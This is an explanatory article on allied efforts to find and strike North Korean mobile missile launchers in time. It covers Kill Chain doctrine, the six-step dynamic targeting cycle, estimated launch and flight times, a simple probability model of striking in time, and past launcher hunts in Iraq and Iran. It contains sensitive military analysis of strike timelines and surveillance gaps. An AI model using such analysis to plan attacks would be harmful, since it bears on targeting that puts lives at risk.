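# Minutes to Decide: AI Decision Support and Allied Strikes on North Korean Missile Launchers

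## What is a time-sensitive strike on a North Korean launcher?

A time-sensitive strike on a North Korean launcher is an attempt to destroy a missile-carrying vehicle during the short period when sensors can detect it and weapons can reach it. North Korea keeps much of its ballistic missile force on such vehicles and hides them in tunnels and other underground sites. South Korea and the United States plan to catch them in the open, before they fire or before they can hide and fire again. Because time is so short, both militaries want software to do some of the work. The South Korean defense ministry's *Defense White Paper 2022* describes one such project, a system that uses AI to merge satellite and aircraft imagery so that leaders can decide in real time.

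### The peninsula and the launcher

Distances in Korea are short. Seoul is about 50 kilometres south of the border, and roughly half of South Koreans live in or around it, within reach of North Korean long-range artillery and missiles. The main US Army base, Camp Humphreys, is about 65 kilometres further south, and US fighters fly from nearby Osan and from Kunsan on the west coast. Japan, which also hosts US air and naval bases, lies across the sea to the east.

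The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has mapped some North Korean missile bases. In *Undeclared North Korea*, its analysts counted ten underground facilities at the Kal-gol base and estimated that it has nine to twelve launchers. They expect the base to fire Hwasong-6 missiles at targets throughout South Korea and longer-range Hwasong-9s at US bases and civilian targets in southern Japan. The KN-23, a newer short-range missile, flew 800 kilometres in a September 2021 launch according to South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff, or 750 according to Japan's defence ministry. Open Nuclear Network's *The First DPRK Missile Launch from a Railmobile Launcher* pointed out that a range of 800 kilometres would cover all of South Korea and part of Japan. A crew can therefore fire from a valley deep inside North Korea without driving towards the border, so the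 allies have to watch the whole country.

A transporter erector launcher, or launcher for short, is a vehicle that carries a missile, raises it and fires it. In each firing cycle, the crew drives from a shelter to a firing position, stops, raises the missile, fires, and goes back under cover to reload. The time the launcher spends outside its shelter and visible to sensors is its exposure time, which the crew has good reason to keep short.

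In September 2021, North Korea fired missiles from a train almost next to the tunnel that had sheltered it. 38 North's *It's the Launcher, Not the Missile* (2021) describes the state media video, in which a locomotive and two railcars back out of the tunnel and the end car fires two missiles in turn. Researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, traced the firing point to a railway in Yangdok County with dozens of tunnels along it. They wrote in RUSI's *Training Day* that such tunnels suit crews who want to fire and withdraw.

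Solid fuel shortens the cycle further. A solid-fuel missile leaves its shelter already fueled, whereas crews must still fuel many older liquid-fuel missiles, with a convoy of tankers and support trucks around them. According to CIA imagery reports from the 1980s cited by CSIS, China's older DF-3 needed about 30 ground support trucks, while its solid-fuel DF-21 needed around six vehicles, including the launcher. A smaller convoy is harder to spot by satellite, and the crew needs less time to launch. Crews of the Soviet missile on which North Korea's KN-02 is based needed about 16 minutes to move and fire.

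The number of launchers also matters. In a 2026 newspaper column, *Can South Korea's missile command deter a nuclear North?*, Nam put the number of four-tube launchers that North Korea had recently deployed at 250. He is a former head of the Agency for Defense Development, South Korea's weapons research agency. If he is right, each launcher that the allies miss can leave them facing four missiles. Some missiles may need no vehicle, so hunting launchers would not stop them. North Korea probably tested a KN-23 from a silo in March 2023. With silos, the first sign of an attack could be the missile coming out of the ground, as The War Zone's *Silo-Launched Ballistic Missile Capability Likely Tested By North Korea* explained.

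### One launcher, six steps

A target is time-sensitive when a force must strike it within a short period because it will soon move, hide or fire. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, must also have validated the target as needing an immediate response.

Planners usually take 72 to 96 hours to prepare each day's list of air missions, so it won't include a launcher that left its tunnel this morning. Staff handle such a launcher through what the Air Force calls dynamic targeting, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers and airmen call this sequence a "kill chain", a general term that isn't specific to Korea. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example from Baghdad. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in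 a neighbourhood of the city. Controllers rerouted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater. Hussein survived, and US troops captured him that December.

Now imagine a four-tube launcher with solid-fuel missiles, waiting in a mountain tunnel. Before dawn its crew drives it out.

To *find* the launcher, the allies need a sensor pointed at the right place. Analysts have already marked a tunnel in one valley as a site to watch, and a drone's radar picks up a large vehicle that was not there an hour ago. A person or a piece of software proposes this candidate for a closer look and, if it still appears to be a launcher, for attack. This proposal is called a target nomination.

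Staff next *fix* the object, which means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. It could be a launcher, a fuel truck or a decoy, so they turn other sensors on it, perhaps at the expense of another search. The Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of vehicle it is; and, when possible, what its crew intends. Staff also estimate how long the launcher will stay within reach, because that determines which weapons are worth considering.

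The launcher then sets off down a wooded road, and someone has to *track* it. If the sensors lose it under the trees, the staff go back to fixing it, and possibly to finding it, while it moves closer to its firing position.

In the *target* step, staff choose a weapon and get permission to use it. They check the likely harm to civilians, the law of war, the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and the position of friendly forces. They match the available aircraft and missiles to the launcher and present options to whoever has the authority to approve the strike. The Air Force warns that this can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements, and advises staff to run it alongside the others where they can.

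To *engage*, staff reconfirm that the launcher is hostile and send the order to a pilot or missile crew, who must receive and understand it. Firing the weapon ends the sensor-to-shooter time, which starts when the target is first detected. The launcher can still drive off or fire while the weapon is in flight.

Finally, the staff *assess* the result. They look for a burning vehicle, missiles still in their tubes, or the plywood remains of a decoy, and recommend a second strike if the first failed.

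Rushing adds risk at each of these points. The risks the Air Force lists are friendly fire, harm to non-combatants, using a poorly suited weapon because the aircraft carrying it was close, and sending a crew into defended airspace without the usual jamming and escort. Commanders are supposed to weigh these against the harm the target will do if they leave it alone. They are also supposed to decide how much risk they will accept before a target appears, because deciding once the launcher is on the road uses up part of the time available to strike it.

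### Kill Chain and its neighbours

The capitalised term Kill Chain refers to South Korea's concept for striking North Korean missiles before launch when an attack appears imminent. The defence ministry defines it as an offensive system that detects key targets, including missile command posts, support systems and mobile launchers, and eliminates them if there are clear indicators that North Korea means to use them. Korea Air and Missile Defense intercepts missiles after launch, with systems that can engage a missile at least twice at different altitudes. South Korea deployed a new system for this purpose in 2026 (Jhoo, 2026, *S. Korea deploys next-generation missile defense system as N. Korean threat escalates*). Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation threatens North Korea's leadership and core facilities if the North uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. It and Kill Chain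 are both offensive programmes, but according to CSIS only the retaliation plan seeks to bring down the North Korean regime. The Korea Times' *JCS chief inspects aerial defense posture aboard KF-21 fighter jet* (2026) still used all three names in November 2026. Officials have also talked of a "Kill Web", which The Korea Times (2023) described as a more flexible approach that adds cyber operations and electronic warfare and lets field officers revise their first choice of target.

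### Before the first launch, after a launch, and in wartime

The six steps stay the same whether or not anyone has fired. What the allies need to know before they engage does not.

A strike before North Korea's first launch is preemptive, meaning that it targets an opponent believed to be about to attack. In the strict sense, Kill Chain refers to this kind of strike. The difficulty is judging whether North Korea intends to attack. Good sensors can show that a vehicle is a launcher and that it has raised its missile, but crews also raise missiles during exercises and test preparations. If the allies misread these signs and strike, they will have fired the first shot of a war.

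Once radar shows that a missile is heading for South Korea rather than an empty stretch of sea, the launch is clearly an attack. The launch also reveals the launcher's position. South Korea's defence ministry wants early-warning satellites partly because they can identify launch points and so help its forces to shoot back. A strike at this stage can stop the launcher from firing again, while missile defence deals with the missile already in the air. In 2021 a North Korean railcar fired two missiles from the same spot, and a four-tube launcher may have three left after its first shot. The ministry defines Kill Chain as a system for use before launch, but its Kill Chain plans also cover disrupting and destroying North Korean missile systems afterwards.

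In a war already under way, launchers are targets from the start. The commander can list them as time-sensitive in advance, keep aircraft on call near the valleys where they are likely to be, and delegate authority to engage to the officers with the best view of the situation. Launchers are still hard to identify, and the same drones and fighters are needed for other urgent targets.

Even during a war, the allies may still have to judge what North Korea intends. In *Navigating South Korea's Plan for Preemption*, published in War on the Rocks, Clint Work, a specialist on the US-South Korean alliance, argued that South Korea would probably decide to fire at North Korea's missiles after some form of aggression, perhaps in the middle of a conventional war. The allies would then be trying to prevent a first nuclear launch while conventional missiles were already flying. Nam describes the missiles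 on the new four-tube launchers as able to carry tactical nuclear warheads, and it is hard to see how a drone overhead could show which warhead a given missile has.

### The weapons

South Korea's defence ministry divides its attacks into disruption, which means hitting the fixed sites that support missile operations, and destruction, which means hitting the missiles and launchers themselves. It assigns surface-to-surface guided weapons and high-yield missiles to fixed targets. For mobile targets it relies on fifth-generation fighters, in practice the F-35A stealth aircraft, and long-range air-to-surface missiles. The reason seems clear. A ballistic missile generally flies to the coordinates its crew entered, so it can miss a launcher that has moved, whereas a pilot can look for the launcher again.

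The best-known South Korean missiles belong to the Hyunmoo family. An older CSIS table gives ranges of 300 to 800 kilometres for the Hyunmoo-2 ballistic missiles and 500 to 1,500 for the slower Hyunmoo-3 cruise missiles. Work lists the Hyunmoo family for both Kill Chain and retaliation, and also lists submarines that carry ballistic missiles. The much heavier Hyunmoo-5 belongs to the retaliation plan, according to Naval News' *South Korea's Hyunmoo-V Ballistic Missile and Joint Strike Ship*. The shorter-range Korean Tactical Surface-to-Surface Missile (KTSSM) is officially a core part of Kill Chain, but its stated targets are artillery bunkers and camouflaged sites that threaten Seoul, according to Mandal's *South Korea deploys new surface-to-surface missile*. A vehicle-mounted successor is due by 2027. South Korea has also flown a hypersonic glide vehicle for the first time, but it is still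 a test article, according to Honrada's *South Korea's hypersonic leap runs into North Korea's nuclear wall* (2026).

The obvious American ground weapon is the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS), a ballistic missile. C4ISRNET's *South Korea to create new command that would control strategic weapons* shows US forces firing it alongside the Hyunmoo-2 in a combined exercise in July 2017. US fighters based in South Korea could also take part in a strike. The larger American contribution may be to the first three steps, since Work noted in 2023 that South Korea still depended on the United States for key surveillance and reconnaissance. The ministry also plans to acquire systems that need not destroy anything directly, such as electromagnetic pulse bombs and electronic warfare aircraft.

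### What is public, what is reported, what is secret

The definitions are public, though some are ageing. South Korea's defence ministry has not published a white paper since the 2022 edition. It drafted one for 2024 but held it back after President Yoon Suk Yeol's failed attempt at martial law, and officials expected a new one by the end of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Defense ministry to publish white paper for 1st time in 4 years* (2026). The principles of American doctrine are public in the Air Force's account of the six steps and in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which the Pentagon keeps in its freedom-of-information reading room. The working manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, and further appendices are on a classified network.

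Most of the numbers are outside estimates. South Korea did not disclose how many KTSSMs it had deployed. Eveleth (2026), in *KTSSMing Them Softly*, put the figure at more than 300, in concrete blockhouses at three sites in the north of the country, after he and a colleague matched official photographs to a missile base outside Seoul. The count of launchers at Kal-gol comes from CSIS's analysts. Both figures could be far off. The figure of 250 four-tube launchers comes from North Korea, which has an interest in making the total look large. Its state media announced in August 2024 that the 250 had gone to frontline units, and Nam's column repeats the number.

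The operational plans, target lists and actual timings are secret, and so is the US instruction on how commanders get approval to strike especially sensitive targets. South Korea's defense ministry promises to act on "clear signs" that the North is about to use its missiles, but its white paper does not list those signs.

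## How many minutes would the allies have?

Against North Korea's newer solid-fuel missiles, the allies would probably have fewer than ten minutes between the launcher coming into view and its first shot. South Korea planned Kill Chain for missiles that took longer to launch, and its published goal is to finish the whole sequence in under thirty minutes. Both figures are uncertain because most of the estimates reached the public through newspapers, and the people who gave them did not all count from the same moment.

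### The thirty-minute goal

South Korea's defence ministry intends to detect, identify, decide and strike in less than thirty minutes, according to *South Korea’s Revitalized “Three-Axis” System*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

Press accounts divide the thirty minutes by step. Three days after North Korea's third nuclear test, Hong (2013), in *Even a Preemptive Strike Cannot Destroy All the Scattered Nuclear Facilities*, wrote that soldiers would have one minute to detect the target, one to establish its coordinates, and three to choose a weapon and decide whether to attack. The strike would then destroy the target within 25 minutes. The four figures add up to the ministry's goal of thirty, but Hong names no source for them. The wording could also mean that the 25 minutes cover the whole sequence, which would leave twenty for the strike.

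Choi Jong-kun, then a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, used the same figures of one, one and three minutes in a newspaper article that October, which Sino-NK's *The "Myth" of the Kill, Kill, Kill Chain* (2013) summarised in English. He gave no figure for the strike and said only that it must land before the North could launch. Two writers therefore agree on five minutes for seeing and deciding, possibly because they drew on the same briefing, but only Hong gives 25 minutes for the strike. The split looks more like a reported planning figure than an official timetable.

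Choi did not think the military could meet it. His first minute starts with signs that North Korea intends to attack, which are harder to detect than a vehicle on a road. South Korea lacked military satellites and reconnaissance drones of its own. It could ask the United States for help, but he doubted that the information would arrive in time. He also pointed to December 2012, when the South failed to detect the launch of a 30-metre rocket whose position had been publicly known for days.

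### How long a crew needs to fire

According to analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's 2022 article *South Korea's risky 'Kill Chain' plans to counter North Korea nuclear threat*, planners first proposed Kill Chain in 2010 on the assumption that most North Korean missiles were old Soviet types. Crews took up to 40 minutes to fuel and launch those missiles. Thirty minutes is a sensible goal against a missile that takes 40 minutes to launch, since it leaves a ten-minute margin if the allies find the launcher late.

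The same article gives a much shorter figure for the KN-23. Lee Il-woo of the Korea Defence Network, a think tank, said crews could launch it from mobile launchers in five minutes. In Hong's breakdown, detecting, locating and deciding also take five minutes. If Lee is right, a crew could fire at about the moment the South Korean commander gave the order, before the allies had launched their weapon.

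Other estimates fall in between. In February 2017, North Korea tested the Pukguksong-2, a solid-fuel missile carried in a canister on a tracked vehicle. South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers that solid fuel had cut launch preparation to less than ten minutes, according to *North Korea's Missile Prep Time 'Effectively Nullifies' South's Defenses* (2017), an article in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik News relayed South Korean press reports.

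According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the United States might now get only "a dozen minutes or so" of warning before an intercontinental missile launch. He said older missiles had given it tens of minutes and sometimes a full hour. North Korea had built what he called mobile erectors, which carry a ready-to-fire missile to a round concrete pad and raise it there. With older launchers, crews had to raise the missile and then fuel it. Selva counted from the first signs that a crew was readying a missile, so his dozen minutes may include activity not counted in Lee's five.

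Exposure times are harder to estimate for trains and silos. North Korean state media claimed that the crew of the 2021 rail launch moved and deployed rapidly. Open Nuclear Network did not try to time the launch, but noted that the two longest tunnels near the firing point are about 2.8 and 1.3 kilometres long. A crew that stops at the mouth of such a tunnel exposes the train for little longer than it takes to raise the missile and fire. For silos, NK News' *North Korea’s new silo-based missile raises risk of prompt preemptive strikes* warned that the regime could launch tactical nuclear weapons "at moment's notice". A silo has no exposure time in the usual sense, because no launcher has to drive into the open. But it can't move, so the allies can spend months looking for it and add it to a list of fixed targets.

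North Korea's largest missiles may be easier to hit before launch. NK News' *Why guidance systems are the Achilles’ heel of North Korea’s missile arsenal* examined launch sites and suggested that the guidance systems North Korea relies on leave its big strategic missiles vulnerable at that stage. But those missiles are meant for American cities and for bases across the Pacific. North Korea would more likely use its fast, short-range missiles against Seoul.

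The latest of these estimates, Lee's five minutes, dates from 2022. Two years later, North Korea announced the delivery of its 250 four-tube launchers, and none of the estimates covers how long the crew of such a launcher waits between shots.

Exposure time includes the drive out and the drive back as well as preparation. To prevent the first shot, the allies would have to strike before the missile leaves the launcher. They could still prevent a second salvo by striking before the crew gets back under cover, which might be several minutes later.

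### How long a missile flies

If the strike fails, the North Korean missile's flight time is how long people in Seoul have before it lands. The same physics determines how long an allied ballistic missile takes to reach the launcher.

A simple formula gives a first estimate. Imagine a missile that gets all its speed at once, meets no air, and flies over flat ground. It leaves at 45 degrees, the angle that carries it furthest for a given speed. At that angle it climbs as fast as it moves forward; call this speed u. Gravity needs u/g seconds to stop the climb and the same again to bring the missile down, so the flight lasts T = 2u/g. Over that time the missile covers a distance R = uT. Replacing u with gT/2 gives R = gT²/2, and therefore

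T = √(2R/g)

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. This works out at about 101 seconds for 50 kilometres, 202 for 200, 286 for 400 and 452 for 1,000.

Real flights take longer than the formula gives. Yang (2022), in *북한 핵･WMD대응을 위한 국방전략*, a Korean-language paper for the Asan Institute in Seoul on defence strategy against North Korean nuclear weapons, puts the flight at about five minutes for 300 kilometres and nine for 1,000. The formula gives 4.1 and 7.5 minutes, so Yang's figures are about a fifth longer.

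Most of the gap comes from powered flight, because a real missile averages only about half its full speed while its motor burns. If the motor burns for one minute, with steady acceleration along the same 45-degree line, the 300-kilometre flight takes a little over 300 seconds, close to Yang's five minutes. As a rule of thumb, a burn adds roughly its own duration to the flight time.

Drag also slows the missile, mostly near the ground at either end. It matters more for short shots, because a missile on a 45-degree path peaks at a quarter of its range. On a 50-kilometre shot, the missile never rises above 12.5 kilometres and spends the entire flight in fairly thick air, so the 101-second figure is the least reliable of the four. The curve of the Earth matters only at longer distances, adding about 20 seconds at 1,000 kilometres.

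Flight time also depends on the shape of the path. For a launch angle θ, the formula becomes T = √(2R tan θ/g), so a lower angle shortens the flight. In terms of the peak height H, the formula is T = √(8H/g). Yang writes that North Korea can fire missiles on paths that stay under 50 kilometres, to avoid South Korean sensors as far as possible. With a peak of 50 kilometres, the idealised flight lasts 202 seconds whatever the range. Over 400 kilometres, that is 84 seconds shorter than the 45-degree path. For a missile like the KN-23, drag would make the difference smaller, as would pulling up during descent to dodge interceptors. A crew can also fire almost straight up, as North Korea has done in long-range missile tests, which can keep a missile in the air for far longer than its distance would suggest.

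South Korea's military has estimated that a Scud, an older Soviet-designed missile, would take four to five minutes to reach South Korean airspace from south of Pyongyang, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *North Korea missile could reach South in ‘tens of minutes,’ Seoul says*. The formula gives just under three and a half minutes for the distance from Pyongyang to Seoul, a little under 200 kilometres. Adding a one-minute burn brings the total to nearly four and a half.

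Yoon Suk-yeol used a shorter figure in January 2022, while he was running for president. He argued that a nuclear missile flying at Mach 5 or more would reach the Seoul area within a minute, as Asia News Network's *Seoul faces conundrum over option of North Korea preemptive strike* reported. A missile already moving at Mach 5 covers about 100 kilometres in a minute, but it has to start from rest, and even from the border the formula gives 101 seconds to Seoul. CSIS analysts place North Korea's forward missile belt 50 to 90 kilometres north of the border. A flight from there to Seoul would take about two and a half minutes by the formula, and over three minutes if the burn lasted a minute.

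A ballistic missile fired from 300 kilometres away would use about five of Hong's 25 minutes for the strike. A jet or cruise missile, covering perhaps 15 kilometres a minute, would need 20, which is much closer to Hong's figure. A jet would also need a little time to get airborne. The South China Morning Post's *Inside South Korea’s secretive air defence hub that aims to scramble jets* reported in 2025 that the air operations centre at Osan aims to have jets responding within two minutes. But those jets defend South Korean airspace, and a pilot who has to hunt for a launcher needs a different weapon and probably a longer briefing. An aircraft already circling near the valley would save most of that time.

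### The chance of striking in time

A small model shows how these times combine. It needs three quantities, all in minutes:

- E is the exposure time, up to the shot that the allies want to prevent.
- τ (tau) is the interval between sensor passes over the launcher's position.
- C is the total chain time, from the detection to the weapon's impact. It is the sensor-to-shooter time plus the weapon's flight.

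Suppose E = 10, C = 5 and τ = 30, and a radar sweeps the valley at 6:00 and 6:30. A crew that drives out at 6:05 fires undetected at 6:15. A crew that drives out at 6:22 is detected at 6:30 but fires at 6:32, three minutes before the allied weapon lands. A crew that drives out at 6:27 is also detected at 6:30, but the weapon lands at 6:35, two minutes before the crew planned to fire.

Only crews that come out between 6:25 and 6:30 lose the race. That is five minutes in every thirty, or 1 in 6. In general the first look has to come within E − C minutes of the crew leaving cover, so the chance of striking in time is

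P = (E − C)/τ

as long as C is less than E and E − C is no more than τ. If C is as long as E or longer, the chance is zero. If E − C is longer than τ, every launcher gets a look early enough and the chance is one.

If the allies cut C from five minutes to two, the chance rises from 17 to 27 percent. If they instead halve τ to 15, it rises to 33 percent. Doing both raises it to 53 percent, because the gains multiply.

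Cutting C to two minutes would be very hard because C includes the weapon's flight. Even in the idealised formula, a ballistic missile takes 101 seconds to fly 50 kilometres, leaving 19 seconds to recognise the launcher, pick a weapon and get permission. From 200 kilometres away, the flight alone takes longer than two minutes. Better software can shorten only the steps before firing, so a two-minute chain in practice needs an armed drone or aircraft already close to the launcher.

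### Faster decisions or more frequent looks

Halving the chain time C raises the chance more than halving τ does if C is more than two-thirds of the exposure time E, and less if C is below that share. The table applies this to four cases. The first uses the 40-minute preparation time as the exposure and the ministry's 30-minute goal as the chain. The third uses Selva's dozen minutes, and the fourth uses Lee's five. The other values are illustrative.

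| Case | E | C | τ | Chance now | With C halved | With τ halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old liquid-fuel missile, thirty-minute chain | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| The worked example | 10 | 5 | 30 | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| A dozen minutes' warning, ten-minute chain | 12 | 10 | 30 | 7% | 23% | 13% |
| KN-23 in five minutes, five-minute chain | 5 | 5 | 30 | 0% | 8% | 0% |

The last row shows why speed matters. When the chain takes as long as the exposure, the allies would arrive too late even if they photographed the valley every minute. Only cutting C helps, at least until C drops below E. With the ministry's thirty minutes in place of five, even halving C would not help.

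Once C is well below E, the allies gain less from each second they cut from the decision than from an extra satellite or drone. In the worked example, cutting C from 2 to an impossible 0 adds only seven percentage points, while halving τ with C at 2 adds 27.

It is uncertain where the allies stand between these cases, but the published assessments suggest that sensing was the scarcer resource. Yang judged in 2022 that South Korea's army, navy and air force had enough precision weapons for Kill Chain, but that South Korea, acting alone, lacked wide-area surveillance from space and could not watch dozens of mobile launchers at once. The Council on Foreign Relations made a similar point about satellites and said that US aircraft provided the main aerial surveillance. South Korea planned to launch five surveillance satellites by 2025 to reduce that dependence.

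According to Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, the United States insisted on keeping control over surveillance and reconnaissance because it worried that South Korea might drag it into a war. Roberts said this in an interview with Bowers and Hiim, two scholars who studied South Korea's strategy for the journal *International Security*. In the model's terms, South Korea can work on much of C by itself but still depends on an ally for much of τ.

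The planned "Kill Web" would shorten both τ and C. Analysts quoted by the South China Morning Post described it as hundreds of low-orbit satellites, mass data transmission, and autonomous weapons that track and destroy launchers. The satellites would shorten τ, and faster data links would shorten C. A weapon that finds the target on its own could reduce both C and the risk of losing the target while the weapon is on its way. The Korea Times contrasted the Kill Web with the existing Kill Chain, which runs its steps in a fixed sequence. If some staff can choose a weapon while others are still confirming the target, C falls even if no one works faster.

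In the model, as long as looks are infrequent, each extra minute spent checking the target lowers the chance of success by 1/τ. That is 3.3 percentage points with a look every thirty minutes and 6.7 with a look every fifteen. But much more frequent looks can leave time for checking. If a drone looks every two minutes, with E = 10 and C = 5, the allies will have seen the launcher by minute two and can hit it by minute seven, which leaves three minutes for a person to check the target without making the strike late.

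### What the model leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that crews come out at random moments. Selva said that North Korea is "very disciplined" about concealing its activities when an American spy satellite is overhead. A crew that needs ten minutes to fire can wait until a satellite has gone and, if it knows the next pass is thirty minutes away, drive out, fire and hide before then. The allies would then have no chance of striking in time, however fast they decided. Against such a crew, a drone on an irregular route could be more useful than another satellite on a published orbit. A second satellite would also add little if it crossed the valley a minute after the first.

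The model also assumes that the sensors recognise a launcher every time they look and never lose it once they have found it. If they recognise it only half the time, because of trees, netting or a nearby decoy, the 1 in 6 becomes about 1 in 12.

Because the model uses fixed values for E and C, it slightly understates the allies' chances in some cases. If E and C are both five minutes, the chance is zero. If half of the crews take eight minutes and the other half take two, the average is still five, but the allies can catch some of the slow crews, and the chance rises to 5 percent. Bad roads, nerves and breakdowns help the allies by slowing some crews.

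Clues about when to look also help. Open Nuclear Network recalled that during the Cold War the United States located Soviet mobile missiles, including those on trains, from their units' radio signals. It also expected that frequent satellite imagery would let analysts map how North Korea's missile trains usually move. Either kind of clue lets the allies point a drone at one valley before the crew comes out, which shortens τ there.

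P is only the chance that the weapon arrives in time. It does not account for the chance that the weapon misses, that the vehicle was not a launcher, or that the crew was only training. It also leaves out the time a president might need to decide whether to start a war. Results from real launcher hunts are a better test than the formula.

Finally, the model describes one launcher, and North Korea has hundreds. Yang counted about 200 launch vehicles, besides trains and submarines. If the allies had a 1 in 3 chance of reaching each launcher, and the outcomes were independent, they could expect to reach about three out of ten. Their chance of reaching all ten would be about 1 in 59,000. Even with a 90 percent chance for each launcher, they would reach all ten only about a third of the time. The outcomes would not be independent, though. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that North Korea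 began firing several missiles from different sites to complicate South Korea's early warning and preemptive strikes. If ten crews drive out in the same quarter of an hour, the same analysts and aircraft have to handle all of them, so C gets longer for the launchers handled last.

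## How often have mobile launchers been found and hit in time?

Air forces have hit mobile launchers in large numbers only where they already controlled the air. In 1991, US and allied aircraft flew thousands of sorties against Iraq's missile force and may not have destroyed any mobile launchers. Israel, later joined by the United States, put hundreds of Iranian launchers out of action in 2025 and 2026, though officials never agreed on how many. Ukraine, which cannot fly freely over Russia, has claimed 14 hits over a few months of 2026. Yoo (2026) reported in *AI's battlefield rise from Ukraine to Iran driving South Korean defense overhaul* that the wars in Ukraine and Iran have pushed South Korea to speed up its own military AI.

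### The Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq fired 86 Scuds during the Gulf War, 40 at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia, according to the US Department of Defense (1996). Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, or about 29 for every Scud fired. The sortie total probably includes attacks on fixed sites.

Aircrews reported striking about 100 mobile launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, reviewed those reports after the war and concluded that most of the targets, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds to the sensors, as the US Department of Defense later recounted. The survey also found that aircrews saw a launch themselves on 42 occasions but could release weapons on only eight. On the other 34, they could not pick out the vehicle even though they knew roughly where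 the missile had just left the ground, which is more than a Kill Chain pilot would know before a first launch.

Iraqi crews used fairly simple methods to make their launchers hard to find and hit in time. They camouflaged the launchers, moved them at night and drove to a new hiding place as soon as they had fired, according to SOF News' *Desert Storm*. Decoys drew aircraft away, and the launchers' electronic signals were too indistinct to reveal their position.

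Commandos on the ground may have done better. Air & Space Forces Magazine repeats a US general's account that teams in western Iraq found nine launchers under a bridge on the Baghdad–Amman highway. Another team found preparations for a barrage of up to 29 missiles, meant to overwhelm the six Patriot batteries defending Israel, and the allies destroyed the site.

Iraq's missile fire fell from an average of five a day in the first ten days of the 1991 Gulf War to one a day over the remaining 33. The Pentagon credits the hunt for launchers. If that is right, the aircraft worked mainly by keeping crews in hiding. But Iraq kept firing, and on 25 February, three days before the war ended, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 Americans.

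### Israel against Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and targeted its missile launchers from the opening days. Iran still fired more than 100 missiles within the first day and more than 370 within four, according to Long War Journal's *Israel targets Iranian ballistic missile launchers and infrastructure* (2025). On the night of 15–16 June it fired about 65, which Israeli military spokesman Effie Defrin said was half of what the crews had planned. The next night it fired about 30.

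Defrin said on 16 June that Israel had destroyed more than 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total (Benson, 2025). Janes, the defence publisher, first reported the claim as 120 in a single night, then reported an Israeli official's correction that the figure covered the whole campaign. By 17 June the military was claiming around half of Iran's launchers, according to ISW (2025), the Institute for the Study of War in Washington. By 24 June it was claiming about 250, or two-thirds, with 100 left, according to a paper by JINSA (2025), a US institute that promotes defence ties with Israel. But The Jerusalem Post reported that some senior Israeli officers had put the share nearer 50 percent.

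Outsiders could confirm much less. Reuters (2025) reported that in mid-June, ISW and the Critical Threats Project, another research group in Washington, judged that Israel had probably destroyed about a third of the launchers. Militarnyi's *Israel Destroys at Least 44 Iranian Ballistic Missile Launchers* describes a count by an open-source analyst known as Elmustek, who found at least 44 launchers hit in the Israeli military's strike videos. He could not identify the model of most of them. His count is a minimum, because a military has no reason to publish every video, but it is less than a fifth of the 250 that Israel claimed.

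Defrin said Israeli aircraft struck more than 20 launch sites on the night of 15–16 June, minutes before their crews were due to fire. This is the Israeli claim closest to what Kill Chain is meant to do, but nobody outside the Israeli military seems to have verified the timing. If the timing is accurate, the weapons must already have been close by, because western Iran is more than 1,000 kilometres from Israel and a jet covering 15 kilometres a minute would need over an hour to get there.

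Israel could keep aircraft that close because it had beaten Iran's air defences. It won control of the air over the parts of Iran that mattered in under two weeks and lost no crewed aircraft, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). Iran's early-warning radars made this easier. They came from older Soviet designs, and operators may have struggled to combine their data with that of newer missile batteries, according to the institute's *Air and Missile Defenses in the June 2025 Israel-Iran War* (2025). Israel also used armed drones, which can circle over a valley for many hours, but it is hard to say how much they added because Israel's published totals do not separate their kills from those of fighters. Strikes that land minutes before a launch do seem to require some form of constant presence overhead.

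A drop in missile fire is weak evidence of how many launchers a campaign has destroyed. Iran's fire fell faster than its number of launchers. When it fired about 30 missiles on the night of 16–17 June, it still had half to two-thirds of its launchers by Israel's own estimates. Some crews were probably hiding. Others were moving, since ISW reported that the strikes had forced units out of western Iran into the centre of the country. Iran also had fewer missiles left to fire, having already used between a third and a half of its long-range missiles by ISW's estimate.

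### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026 and fought until a ceasefire in early April. Iran launched fewer missiles in the first five days combined than on the first day of the 2025 war, according to JINSA. On 19 March the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that ballistic missile attacks on US forces had fallen by 90 percent.

The launcher counts were much less steady. On 11 March Israel's chief of staff said that Iran had lost about two-thirds of its launchers. *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that this left about 160 working out of an estimated 500. The Jerusalem Post quoted one senior Israeli officer who claimed that Iran had lost 75 percent of about 470 launchers, and another who said days later that the figure was about 60 percent. Israel National News relayed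 a Bloomberg report that the number of surviving launchers had barely changed in a week of heavy bombing, mainly because so many were mobile.

By early April the United States had struck more than 12,300 targets in Iran, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2, a US television station. But US intelligence assessed that about half of the launchers were intact, while Israeli officers said that only 20 to 25 percent still worked. Israel Hayom (2026) attributed much of the gap to how each country counted launchers stuck in bombed tunnels and underground bases, which Israel excluded and the United States included. Israel's 60 percent consisted of about 200 launchers destroyed and another 80 cut off behind collapsed entrances, according to a summary of CNN's story reposted by the website Digitpatrox. By that breakdown, Israel had destroyed about 43 percent of the 470 outright.

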